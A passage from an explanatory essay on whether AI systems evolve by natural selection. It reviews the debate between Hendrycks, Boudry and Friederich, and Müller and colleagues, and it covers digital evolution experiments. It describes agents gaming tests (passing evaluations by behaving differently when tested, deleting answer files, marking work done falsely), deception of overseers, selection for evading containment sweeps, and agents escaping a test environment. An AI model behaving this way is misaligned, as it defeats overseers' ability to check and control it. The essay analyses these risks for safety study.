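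Some of that similarity may come from the labelling system. A fine-tuned model has a label that names its parent. Its siblings share this label, but the parent lacks it. About 30% of derived models also have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so the same software may have written many siblings' descriptions. This problem does not affect the findings on individual traits. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 cases, and the stated task in 23%. Laufer and colleagues could also order the twenty most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive, so that 84% of licence changes followed the order.

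In many cases, the original developers had meant their models' descendants to inherit the restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on the same terms, which forbid certain uses. Yet Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure or the habits of open-source developers drove these trends. Either could change the population without selection. If 15% of developers changed the licence when they uploaded a new version, mostly to a more permissive one, permissive licences would become more common even if every model had the same number of children. That change would appear in the second term of the Price equation. Selection would require models with permissive licences to have more children, which Laufer and colleagues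 did not test. Their study establishes that model populations have long lines of descent and that people keep changing what models inherit. Because it relies on labels, it cannot show whether the models' behaviour is evolving, and it includes only relationships that developers recorded.

According to the Brighter Side of News summary, Müller and colleagues cite the decentralised development of open models as one reason to think the ecosystem scenario is plausible. Hugging Face is decentralised in one respect, since no single organisation decides which models have descendants. But a person still has to decide to make each descendant, or to run the software that makes it.

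### Conversations, memories and central servers

Two identical copies of a chatbot come to differ as they hold different conversations, because each copy's next answer depends on the text so far. These differences, like those from random word choice, disappear when the conversations end unless the software saves something from them. If the company trains its next model on conversations that users rated highly, what one copy said may also persist indirectly, by slightly altering every later copy.

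Memory passed on to successors is a clearer source of heredity. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives an example in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Phones and similar devices with AI come to differ because their owners use them differently, but the devices do not reproduce. If parents copy the contents of their devices to new ones for their children, the devices have offspring that resemble them. Nobody has to alter the hardware or teach the AI to copy itself. Rainey points out that families already do something similar when a child gets a parent's old phone with its apps and information still on it.

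How agents share a memory also affects whether they vary. In the shop, selection could favour some agents over others because each had its own notes. If all the agents read and write one common file, any improvement reaches all of them at once, so there is no variation between agents for selection to act on. The shop as a whole and any mistakes in the file may still change quickly. Selection could also operate inside the file if agents keep copying some notes into new entries and delete others.

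In the largest AI services, a company trains one model, runs it on many machines, and replaces it with a new version when it chooses. This arrangement differs from both families with phones and rival lineages of agents. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes such a system as having "persistence without descent". It gathers information from its users, and retraining carries improvements into the next version, which he compares to Lamarckian inheritance. He does not regard this as Darwinian, because the system has no offspring that vary and reproduce at different rates. He contrasts it with AI lineages that have their own cycles of reproduction. A central system could still have large effects, and he argues that it could even change the conditions under which humans evolve.

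Not all biologists would accept that reproduction is essential. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines Darwinian evolution as change over time in the distribution of variation, caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness. By this definition, things that never reproduce can evolve, and the paper supports this with computer simulations. Several rival AI services might then count as an evolving population if customers' choices drove some out of business. But a single model that one company runs everywhere in identical form still would not count, because it has no variation. That would change if the company gave each customer a separate adapter or memory and began to base new customers' versions on those that had earned it the most money.

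### Computer viruses as a test of variation

Computer viruses have been copying themselves without permission for decades, but Boudry and Friederich point out that most have no source of mutation, so their behavior usually stays the same over time.

Some computer viruses do change their appearance. Antivirus companies keep lists of code from known viruses and search for matches. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) explains that designers of polymorphic viruses add code that makes a virus alter itself, so the altered copy may no longer match anything on the list. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, call this cryptic variation because the virus looks different but has the same function. They argue that it produces no differences in fitness, because software that recognises the virus by its behaviour will stop every version.

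This is true of software that watches behaviour, but a disguise can help a virus get past software that looks for known code. A polymorphic virus may still lack heredity. If it makes up a new disguise at random for each copy, one that happens to fool the scanner will not pass to the next generation. The virus does pass on its ability to make disguises, but all its relatives have that ability too. Similarly, an agent that randomly rewords its instructions at every start, always from the same master file, does not pass on any particular wording.

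A few computer viruses have changed by accident in ways that lasted. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that random damage to one copy of the virus W95/CIH altered a piece of code it didn't need, and that most scanners then failed to detect it. The altered virus could still replicate, so its copies also evaded those scanners. In another case, an error in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which live inside documents, and produced thousands of variants. Many could survive because the software skipped damaged instructions, as long as the one command that copied the virus remained intact. Both cases involved heritable variation, and at least for W95/CIH, the variation probably affected fitness. But the variants had no new abilities, and the accidents did not build on one another.

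Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no malicious software that had evolved new functions by itself, only of some failed attempts to write a program that would. They thought the main obstacle was the brittleness of ordinary computer code. In programming languages designed for digital evolution, several percent to tens of percent of random changes leave the program working. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, only a fraction of a percent of the code can change without breaking the program. They say that for complex abilities to evolve, between 10% and 40% of mutations should ideally be neutral, so that a lineage can pass through many harmless changes on its way to a useful one.

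Computer viruses have had enough time to evolve new abilities. In one experiment, bacteria evolved the ability to feed on a new substance after about 31,500 generations, and by one estimate computer viruses could go through as many generations within weeks. But more generations help little if almost every mutant fails to run.

Malware has nevertheless changed a great deal, because people kept rewriting it. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, all of them were the work of human engineers. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of these changes to one plant community replacing another, and attributes them to changes in the computing environment, competition among malicious programs and the response of antivirus software. This process doesn't fit neatly into either the breeder or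 the ecosystem scenario, because people designed the variants but no one controlled which of them spread. A second possible reason malware did not evolve by itself is that an author who could write a better version in an afternoon had little need to wait for mutations.

Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed that a program could get around the brittleness of code by borrowing whole working functions from other software on the same computer, instead of altering single instructions. They supported the idea with cases in which a virus had infected a worm and the two had spread together, but they did not build a program that evolved this way. They also accepted that evolution might mostly lead to harmless forms, as it often does in biology.

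Language models may make the brittleness of code less of an obstacle. A model that can program can rewrite software so that it still runs but does something new, which random changes to machine code almost never achieve. Müller and colleagues similarly argue, according to The Brighter Side of News, that AI systems can draw on vast libraries of public code and reason about which functions would help them survive or replicate. Evolving malware would still need access to a model each time it changed. Malware that carried its own model would be slower to copy and easier to notice than a classic virus, because even a small language model takes up gigabytes and a classic virus took up a few kilobytes. Malware that used a company's model over the internet would stop changing if the company cut off its access.

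## The argument that evolving AI becomes selfish and hard to control

A population of AI copies can evolve without becoming dangerous. The agents in the email shop might get faster for a hundred generations without changing in any other way. Anyone who thinks evolution itself is the threat has to explain which traits it will favour and why people won't be able to breed them out. Hendrycks tries to explain both, and the rest of the debate grew out of replies to him.

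### Hendrycks's argument

His argument has six steps, the first three of which are Lewontin's conditions:

1. AI systems vary.
2. New systems retain traits of earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread further than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems, and competition may make it strong enough to overcome safety measures.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most successful AI systems will therefore tend to act against human interests.

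Companies and armed forces select which AI agents spread. A company adopts whichever agent earns it the most, and its rivals adopt something similar or lose business. Armies do the same for fear of other armies. This process doesn't require agents to copy themselves, so a ban on self-replication wouldn't stop it. In Hendrycks's story, AI systems take over developing new ones only later, once companies have got used to leaving decisions to them.

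He gives an example of how a selfish trait might spread. One company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The agents behave alike most of the time, but sometimes an agent can make money by breaking the law unnoticed, and only the second company's agents will do it. Being hard to switch off is also an advantage. If a business would have to stop work for a week to remove an agent, it will probably keep the agent running. An agent can also spread by seeming more useful than it is.

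Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. This behaviour need not be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does not understand what it is doing when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both.

This definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. By that standard, power looms were selfish too, since they multiplied while weavers lost their work. This breadth makes step 5 easier to accept, but it also makes step 6 less alarming, because evidence that AI systems will put people out of work doesn't show that they will resist shutdown.

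Evolution can produce altruism, as in vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours, so Hendrycks also has to explain why it wouldn't make AI systems kind to us. One cause of altruism in animals is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives spreads if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Humans and AI systems are hardly related, so r is close to zero, and kin selection would favour helping us only if c were also close to zero. But it could favour AI systems that help similar AI systems. Another cause of altruism is reciprocity, which lasts only as long as both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks expects that people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves.

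These mechanisms explain how altruism can arise without anyone selecting for it. People can also select for it. Sheepdogs work for shepherds they aren't related to because shepherds bred the dogs that worked for them.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already weakened safety. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, and discovered some of the abilities of large language models only after releasing them. They gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This history supports his claim about competition, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

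### A small model of the dispute

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offers no formal model. Even a crude one helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose some agents cut corners, and that this makes them more profitable, so operators start a fraction *a* more copies of them in each generation than of honest agents. Suppose also that people catch and remove a fraction *d* of the corner-cutters in each generation before anyone copies them. Corner-cutting then spreads if

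(1 + a) × (1 − d) > 1, or equivalently d < a/(1 + a)

The same threshold applied to the shop's note when some copies lost it, but here people remove the agents that cut corners. If cutting corners doubles the number of copies an agent leaves, people must catch at least half of the corner-cutters in each generation to keep them from spreading. The inequality applies whether the selection is called natural or artificial.

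Hendrycks expects competition to make *a* large and deception to keep *d* small. His critics expect customers, regulators and developers to make *a* small or even negative. Unlike dog breeders, developers who find a bad trait in one copy may also be able to withdraw every copy that inherited it, which raises *d* to nearly 1 for that lineage. They can't do this with copies of an open model on other people's computers.

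### What breeders choose

Boudry and Friederich direct their main objection at step 5. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that it applies to AI in a broad sense, which includes breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no one chooses which variants reproduce. Dogs, for example, meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept such dogs from breeding, so selection has favoured docility in many breeds.

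Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Even where developers use a program that varies and selects AI systems automatically, people decide when to start, change and stop it.

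A domesticated system is not necessarily safe, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out. An army could breed AI systems for killing while keeping full control of their reproduction, much as some owners have bred dogs to be vicious. Their argument therefore shows only that we can't predict from Lewontin's conditions alone whether AI systems will be docile, because the result depends on what the breeders want.

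Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC. One could similarly say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate us into copying them by giving the dogs floppy ears. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay on the paper by Müller and colleagues, Boudry calls such talk redundant because human tastes already explain the result. He compares an AI system that people select for its power to hold users' attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm to users is real either way, but it comes from the pursuit of profit, so that is where regulators would need to look.

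Hendrycks anticipated the breeder objection in an appendix, where he replies that the people nominally in charge often have little choice. A company that bred selfish traits out of its agents might lose to one that didn't, and once businesses depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against it. He compares this to trying to shut down the internet in order to build a more secure one. In his view, a person who selects an AI system to keep up with competitors is carrying out natural selection. The dispute then depends again on *a*, and on whether competition favors or disfavors selfish traits.

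### Selection by markets

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition among companies can produce results that none of them intended, but deny that these results must be dangerous. They give two examples of risky technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even with the accidents included, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors.

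These examples show that competition and safety can coexist, but regulators deserve much of the credit in both industries. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think nuclear rules became so strict that they held the industry back. Airline passengers also have a reason to pay for safety that many buyers of AI systems lack, because a crash could kill them. A company that buys a dishonest sales agent keeps the profits, while the agent's victims bear the losses. In the model above, passengers make *a* negative for a careless airline, but the company's managers may make it positive for a dishonest agent.

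Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences between AI and nuclear reactors. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that no one can list all the ways it might go wrong. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that a technology with many uses will face many kinds of tests, and that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes. They admit that this sometimes went badly, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

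Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animal breeding assumes too much central control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that anyone can cheaply copy and modify open models, and that selection continues after a developer releases a system. The developer may select for docility, but online platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that this is still breeding with many breeders, and that dogs and crops also evolved under thousands of separate owners. He adds that such varied preferences should make AI systems evolve in different directions, so they are less likely to all become selfish.

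That is plausible for traits on which the breeders disagree, but some traits could help an agent under almost any breeder. Suppose one shop selects its agents for speed, another for politeness and a third for low cost. In all three, an agent that staff find hard to replace will tend to stay in service longer and leave more copies. That trait could therefore spread in every shop, though none of the managers wanted it. How fast it spread would depend on how much effort the managers were willing to put into replacing an agent.

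Boudry also cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment, meaning closer agreement between a system's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Newer models score higher on alignment tests, which is good news if the tests are sound, but the higher scores could also result from selecting models that are good at passing tests.

### Deception and rare failures

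An intelligent AI system might realise what people were selecting for and hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this if it understood its situation. But they consider this argument nearly circular, because evolution was supposed to explain how the system became selfish, and here it is selfish from the start. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, while the designers failed to correct the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

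The charge of circularity is fair if deception means deliberate scheming. But evolution can also produce deception without scheming, as it did in moths whose markings fool predators. Selection by people can do the same. Suppose the email shop's managers count how many emails each agent marks as solved. An agent with a note to mark difficult emails as solved without answering them will score well, so the managers will copy it and spread the trick, even though none of their agents was selfish to begin with. Hendrycks describes a real case from training, in which an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points went round in circles hitting the same three targets and never finished the course.

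Such tricks are very different from a desire for power, and a manager who reads a few of the emails will discover this one. But they show that selection by people favours whatever scores well on their chosen measure, which may differ from what they want.

Boudry says it is too early to attribute deception to current language models at all. They learned from text written by people, so they produce deceptive text in situations where a person might deceive. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that the origin of the behaviour matters less than its effect. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolves or emerges from training. Systems might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation.

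In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry responds that real deception requires something at stake. If a moth's disguise works, the genes for it become more common. But once a company has deployed a language model, he argues, its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

This fits a single conversation better than a series of models. Boudry also argues that deception lowers an AI system's fitness, because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. If he is right, deception does affect what gets passed on. Developers select only against the deception they notice, so a model that deceives undetected is more likely to pass its traits on to its successors. This is the kind of feedback loop that Boudry says is missing, though it doesn't give the model a wish to survive.

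Müller and colleagues also worry about failures that developers never see in testing. Developers judge a complex AI system mainly by its behaviour, because they can't tell from its weights what it will do. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biologists' word for an organism's observable traits, and say it limits the search for rare catastrophic failures. Even if an agent passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that did a million jobs a day would fail about 300 times a day. This assumes that the tests resemble the jobs, which they may not.

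Boudry replies that dog breeders have always judged animals by their appearance and behaviour, without knowing anything about their genes. He is right that the method is old, but a mistake has different consequences with AI. A vicious dog is only one animal, whereas a hidden fault in an AI agent is present in all its exact copies, which may meet whatever triggers it on the same day. This risk comes from copying and would exist even if the agents never evolved.

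### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding has mostly been safe because the traits people selected for had little to do with their ability to control the animals or plants. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at opening gates. But developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and so are "closing the very gap that enables human control". On this view, developers could weaken their own control over AI systems even if they always controlled the systems' reproduction and never selected for disobedience.

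Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades, and the best now play far better than any human, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that someone would have to program it or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can become much better at a task without acquiring new aims, but they are a poor guide to general-purpose agents because they contain no information about anything outside the game. Boudry and Friederich themselves write that developers will have strong incentives to create systems that understand what they are and how they affect the world, because such systems will be more powerful. Such an agent could understand the software that restricts it and the people who operate it.

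An agent might get round a restriction because of a badly worded instruction, a fault in its training or a criminal's request, and a more capable agent would be more likely to succeed. Müller and colleagues therefore don't need to claim that intelligence creates a wish to escape. In the small model, intelligence then lowers *d* even if it has no effect on the agent's aims. In their reply, they add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An agent with a web browser, a memory and a company credit card can do more work and more damage than one without them.

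Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* treats breeding as less dangerous than uncontrolled evolution. It says that evolvable AI is less likely to pose catastrophic risks if people keep the control that a breeder has, but that it could escape that control and go feral.

### Selection for escape

In the ecosystem scenario, no one sets the measure of success. Researchers have created sealed versions of it in programs such as Tierra, where digital organisms compete for memory and processing time. If a similar ecosystem arose on the open internet, people would try to stop it, and their attempts would affect which copies survived. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which promote resistance among bacteria. They argue that any control of evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to evade it.

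Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and security software removes 99% of them in a sweep. The survivors multiply until there are a million again, and the software sweeps again. The table compares a population of identical copies with one in which 100 of the million have an inherited trick that hides them from the software. Hidden and ordinary copies multiply equally fast between sweeps.

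| Sweep | Copies left if all are identical | Copies left if 100 were hidden at the start | Share of these survivors that are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 19,803 | 50% |
| 3 | 10,000 | about 505,000 | 99% |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 990,200 | almost 100% |

The first sweep looks equally successful in both cases. By the fourth, the software is almost useless against the varied population but still removes 99% of the identical copies. If the operators made four sweeps without giving the copies time to multiply, they would probably remove all the identical copies, but they would leave all 100 of the hidden ones. This is the best argument for treating heritable variation as a danger in its own right, because the two populations differed at the start in only one copy in ten thousand.

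Müller and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that imperfect containment is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". Resistance has to exist before selection can favour it. A control that shrinks the population fast enough can eliminate it before a resistant variant appears. Vaccination campaigns never reached everyone, but they still eradicated smallpox. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, so this outcome is possible but rare.

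Boudry accepts the argument about selection for escape. He thinks that AI systems that began to reproduce in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus companies, which has gone on for decades with neither side winning for good. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

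Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, partly because they need them. AI systems would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the machines. Boudry mentions in a footnote, as one exception, that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He explains this as a contest between an unusually intelligent species and large, stupid animals, and says feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems being at least as capable as the feral ones and staying loyal.

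The first feral systems might also be fairly tame. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people selected their ancestors. How long such traits last depends on whether they help or hinder reproduction. An agent that obeyed every request to shut down would leave few copies in the wild, so that kind of docility might disappear quickly.

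Boudry and Friederich add that escaping human control wouldn't necessarily mean blind evolution. Intelligent AI systems might plan their own development, and they see no reason why superintelligent ones would leave it to chance. Such planning would make the variation more deliberate, but it wouldn't end selection unless a single system or a binding agreement controlled all the copying. If many systems made different plans, those whose plans produced the most copies would become more common.

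### How close the ecosystem scenario is

By July 2026, the two sides agreed that breeding and uncontrolled evolution are fundamentally different. Both also think that AI systems that copied themselves, varied and competed in the wild would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry even considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

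They disagree mainly about how soon this could happen. In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, the letter to PNAS that condensed his essay, Boudry wrote that Müller and colleagues overstate "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". Hendrycks goes further than either side and thinks market competition already amounts to natural selection. Müller and colleagues say only that current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

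One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry objects that the agents' success depends on coding tests chosen by people, and that none of them reproduces in the wild. Müller and colleagues respond by pointing instead to the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws.

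The time people would have also depends on how many generations dangerous traits need to evolve and how long each generation lasts. Boudry writes of thousands of generations in one essay and millions in the other. Hendrycks writes that AI systems might pass through several generations in minutes. At one generation per hour, a thousand generations take about six weeks, but a million take 114 years. At one per minute, a million take less than two years. A population of large models would probably evolve more slowly than this, because each copy needs expensive hardware and the benefit of each change takes time to show. Agents that evolved by editing short text files could evolve much faster.

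The two sides also disagree about what to do when no one knows the answer. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle as formulated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. They go further and argue that, since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. They find it alarming that Hendrycks reached conclusions similar to theirs, but their case relies partly on his paper, so the two warnings are not independent.

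Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that suspending AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots was a mistake because the disease caused far more clots. But he takes seriously a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, which he attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration removes part of the disagreement. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would cost most companies very little, and Boudry supports it without relying on the precautionary principle. The principle matters more for expensive measures, such as restrictions on open models.

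Müller and colleagues asked in the original PNAS paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry also objected to this comparison, arguing that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about regulation. In their view, people already knew before 2020 the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and could have done more to close them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all of these routes, and he expects the routes by which AI might go feral to be just as hard to predict.

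Boudry also wrote that current AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and will sit idle forever without a request. Readers of his essay replied by citing agents running on OpenAI's models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that agents can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave them. It doesn't show that AI is evolving, because nothing in the readers' account suggests that some agents left more copies than others or passed on what they had learned.

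Rana and Singh, in the second PNAS letter of that July, suggest making the question of closeness more concrete by examining an AI system for five properties: whether it can create new copies without human help, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it can produce variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it can act on the outside world through tools such as a web browser. The selection pressures they list include test scores and market performance as well as survival and the evasion of controls, so they cover both breeder and ecosystem scenarios. The email shop already has four of the five properties, because its agents keep notes, the notes differ, the managers copy the fastest agents, and the agents can write to customers. The managers would add the fifth, copying without human help, if they let the agents start new agents whenever the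 inbox was full.

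## What digital evolution experiments have shown

Researchers have watched small computer programs evolve since about 1990, and their experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence about how a population of AI copies might evolve. Some of the programs became parasites, and others got past a test designed to eliminate them, although none had any intelligence. Lehman, Clune and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In the first, a small-scale version of the breeder scenario, the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that gives each program a score, and the software makes more copies of the high scorers. The second is an isolated version of the ecosystem scenario. It has no score, and programs become more common if they get enough memory and processor time to copy themselves.

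| System | What multiplied | How copies came to differ | What was scarce | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs that began at 80 instructions | Random bit flips and faulty copying | Memory and processor time | No one |
| Avida | Similar small programs | Random mutations | Processor time | Researchers, who rewarded certain tasks |
| Computational Life | Strings of 64 bytes, random at first | Programs overwrote one another, usually with some random mutation | Space in a population of fixed size | No one |
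| Digital Red Queen | Programs that fight in a simulated computer | A language model rewrote them | Places in an archive of the best programs | Researchers |
| Spore.fun | AI agents with their own cryptocurrency tokens | Token owners voted on the traits of new agents | Money and attention | Traders and social media users |

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to create digital organisms that could evolve without a goal set by people. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions in its memory. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program calculated its length from markers at its start and end, reserved a free block of memory of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The new copy got its own share of processor time and did the same.

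Tierra flipped one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it ran, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions programs copied. When the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. Ray set no other standard for survival, but his settings still affected what evolved. For example, if every program got an equal slice of processor time, short programs had an advantage because they had less to copy.

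Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. One kind needed only a single flipped bit. The original program had a marker in the middle, where its copying routine began, and the mutation made this marker identical to the one at the end. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, code in a neighbour's memory, so the offspring could use the copying routine of a complete program nearby. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed better for space.

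Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite multiplied a little and died out, whereas it could coexist indefinitely with the original 80-instruction program. Later parasites got around the resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine did not hand control back, so the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite.

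Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving populations of closely related programs. These populations evolved programs that could copy themselves only with the help of similar neighbours, and then others that exploited this cooperation. The Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original, while the largest had over 23,000 instructions.

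According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues use Tierra to support their claim that selfish behaviour is the default when multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem. Tierra shows that exploitation can begin with a tiny accident and spread without anyone selecting for it. But the first parasites depended on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Without that, the 45-instruction program would have left no offspring. The result is therefore evidence about how selection acts when programs can exploit one another's capabilities, and an AI ecosystem would need to allow something similar, such as agents using one another's tools or accounts.

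Ray worried that programs evolving on a real computer might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. In Tierra, the programs were only data to the real machine, like the text in a word processor. He added that ordinary machine code might be too brittle to evolve much anyway. Iliopoulos and colleagues later blamed the same brittleness for the failure of computer viruses to evolve new functions.

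### Avida and Ofria's test

Avida, a later system, keeps each program in its own protected memory, which blocks the method Tierra's first parasites used. It also gives researchers more influence over what evolves, because they choose logic tasks for the programs to perform on the numbers they receive. Programs that perform these tasks get extra processor time, so they can copy themselves faster. Avida lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios because people decide what to reward, but the programs still copy themselves and compete.

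In some Avida experiments, parasites evolved alongside their hosts. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues report that this conflict repeatedly led to more complex functions. A likely reason is that the parasites kept changing which hosts did well. When rewards are fixed, a population can stop changing much once it has evolved the ability to earn them, but a parasite that adapts to the most common hosts gives an advantage to hosts that do something different.

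Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who helped develop Avida, saw a more troubling kind of adaptation while studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while but then, to Ofria's surprise, began to rise.

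Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and went back to the main population, where they copied faster than their parents. He then made the test's inputs vary at random, like those in the main environment. This helped, but programs then evolved that performed a rewarded task only some of the time. A program that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

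Such a gamble can succeed because each mutant is tested only once, while its extra speed helps in every later generation. Suppose each mutant leaves 1.5 copies per generation and each ordinary program leaves one. If the test deletes 50 of 100 mutants, the other 50 will have about 113 descendants after two generations, compared with 100 for 100 ordinary programs.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This check measured copying rates in the environment where the programs normally ran, so there was no separate test in which they could behave differently.

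Each of these programs was a short list of instructions with no awareness of being tested, and mutation produced variants without regard to the test. The system deleted variants that were faster during the test, so the faster variants that survived were fast only outside it. Repeated copying and deletion are enough to explain this result, even though it looks like deception.

The same thing could happen in the email shop. Suppose the managers test every new agent with sample emails from an invented customer named Jane Test. An agent with the note "Always give Jane Test a full answer" will pass, however badly it treats real customers, and the note can spread without any agent understanding its purpose. A language model might also guess that Jane Test isn't real, and then such a note could appear much sooner than by random mutation.

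In an essay for Max Planck Research, Rainey (2023) concludes from Ofria's experience that self-replicating systems can evolve in directions that are hard to control, let alone predict. He thinks natural selection could be a highly effective but risky way to train AI, because what evolves may not share its trainers' goals. He stresses that Avida's programs are far simpler than current AI systems. However, his account ends with the programs getting past the randomised test and omits the method that finally worked. The full story supports his warning about simple tests, but it also shows that an experimenter who can observe every lineage can keep control.

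It is also only one anecdote. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and called the result a collection of greatest hits, so we can't use it to estimate how often programs defeat such tests. Many of the other stories come from breeding experiments in which researchers controlled all the copying. In one, a program called GenProg evolved repairs to faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its rivals.

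### Self-replicators from random code

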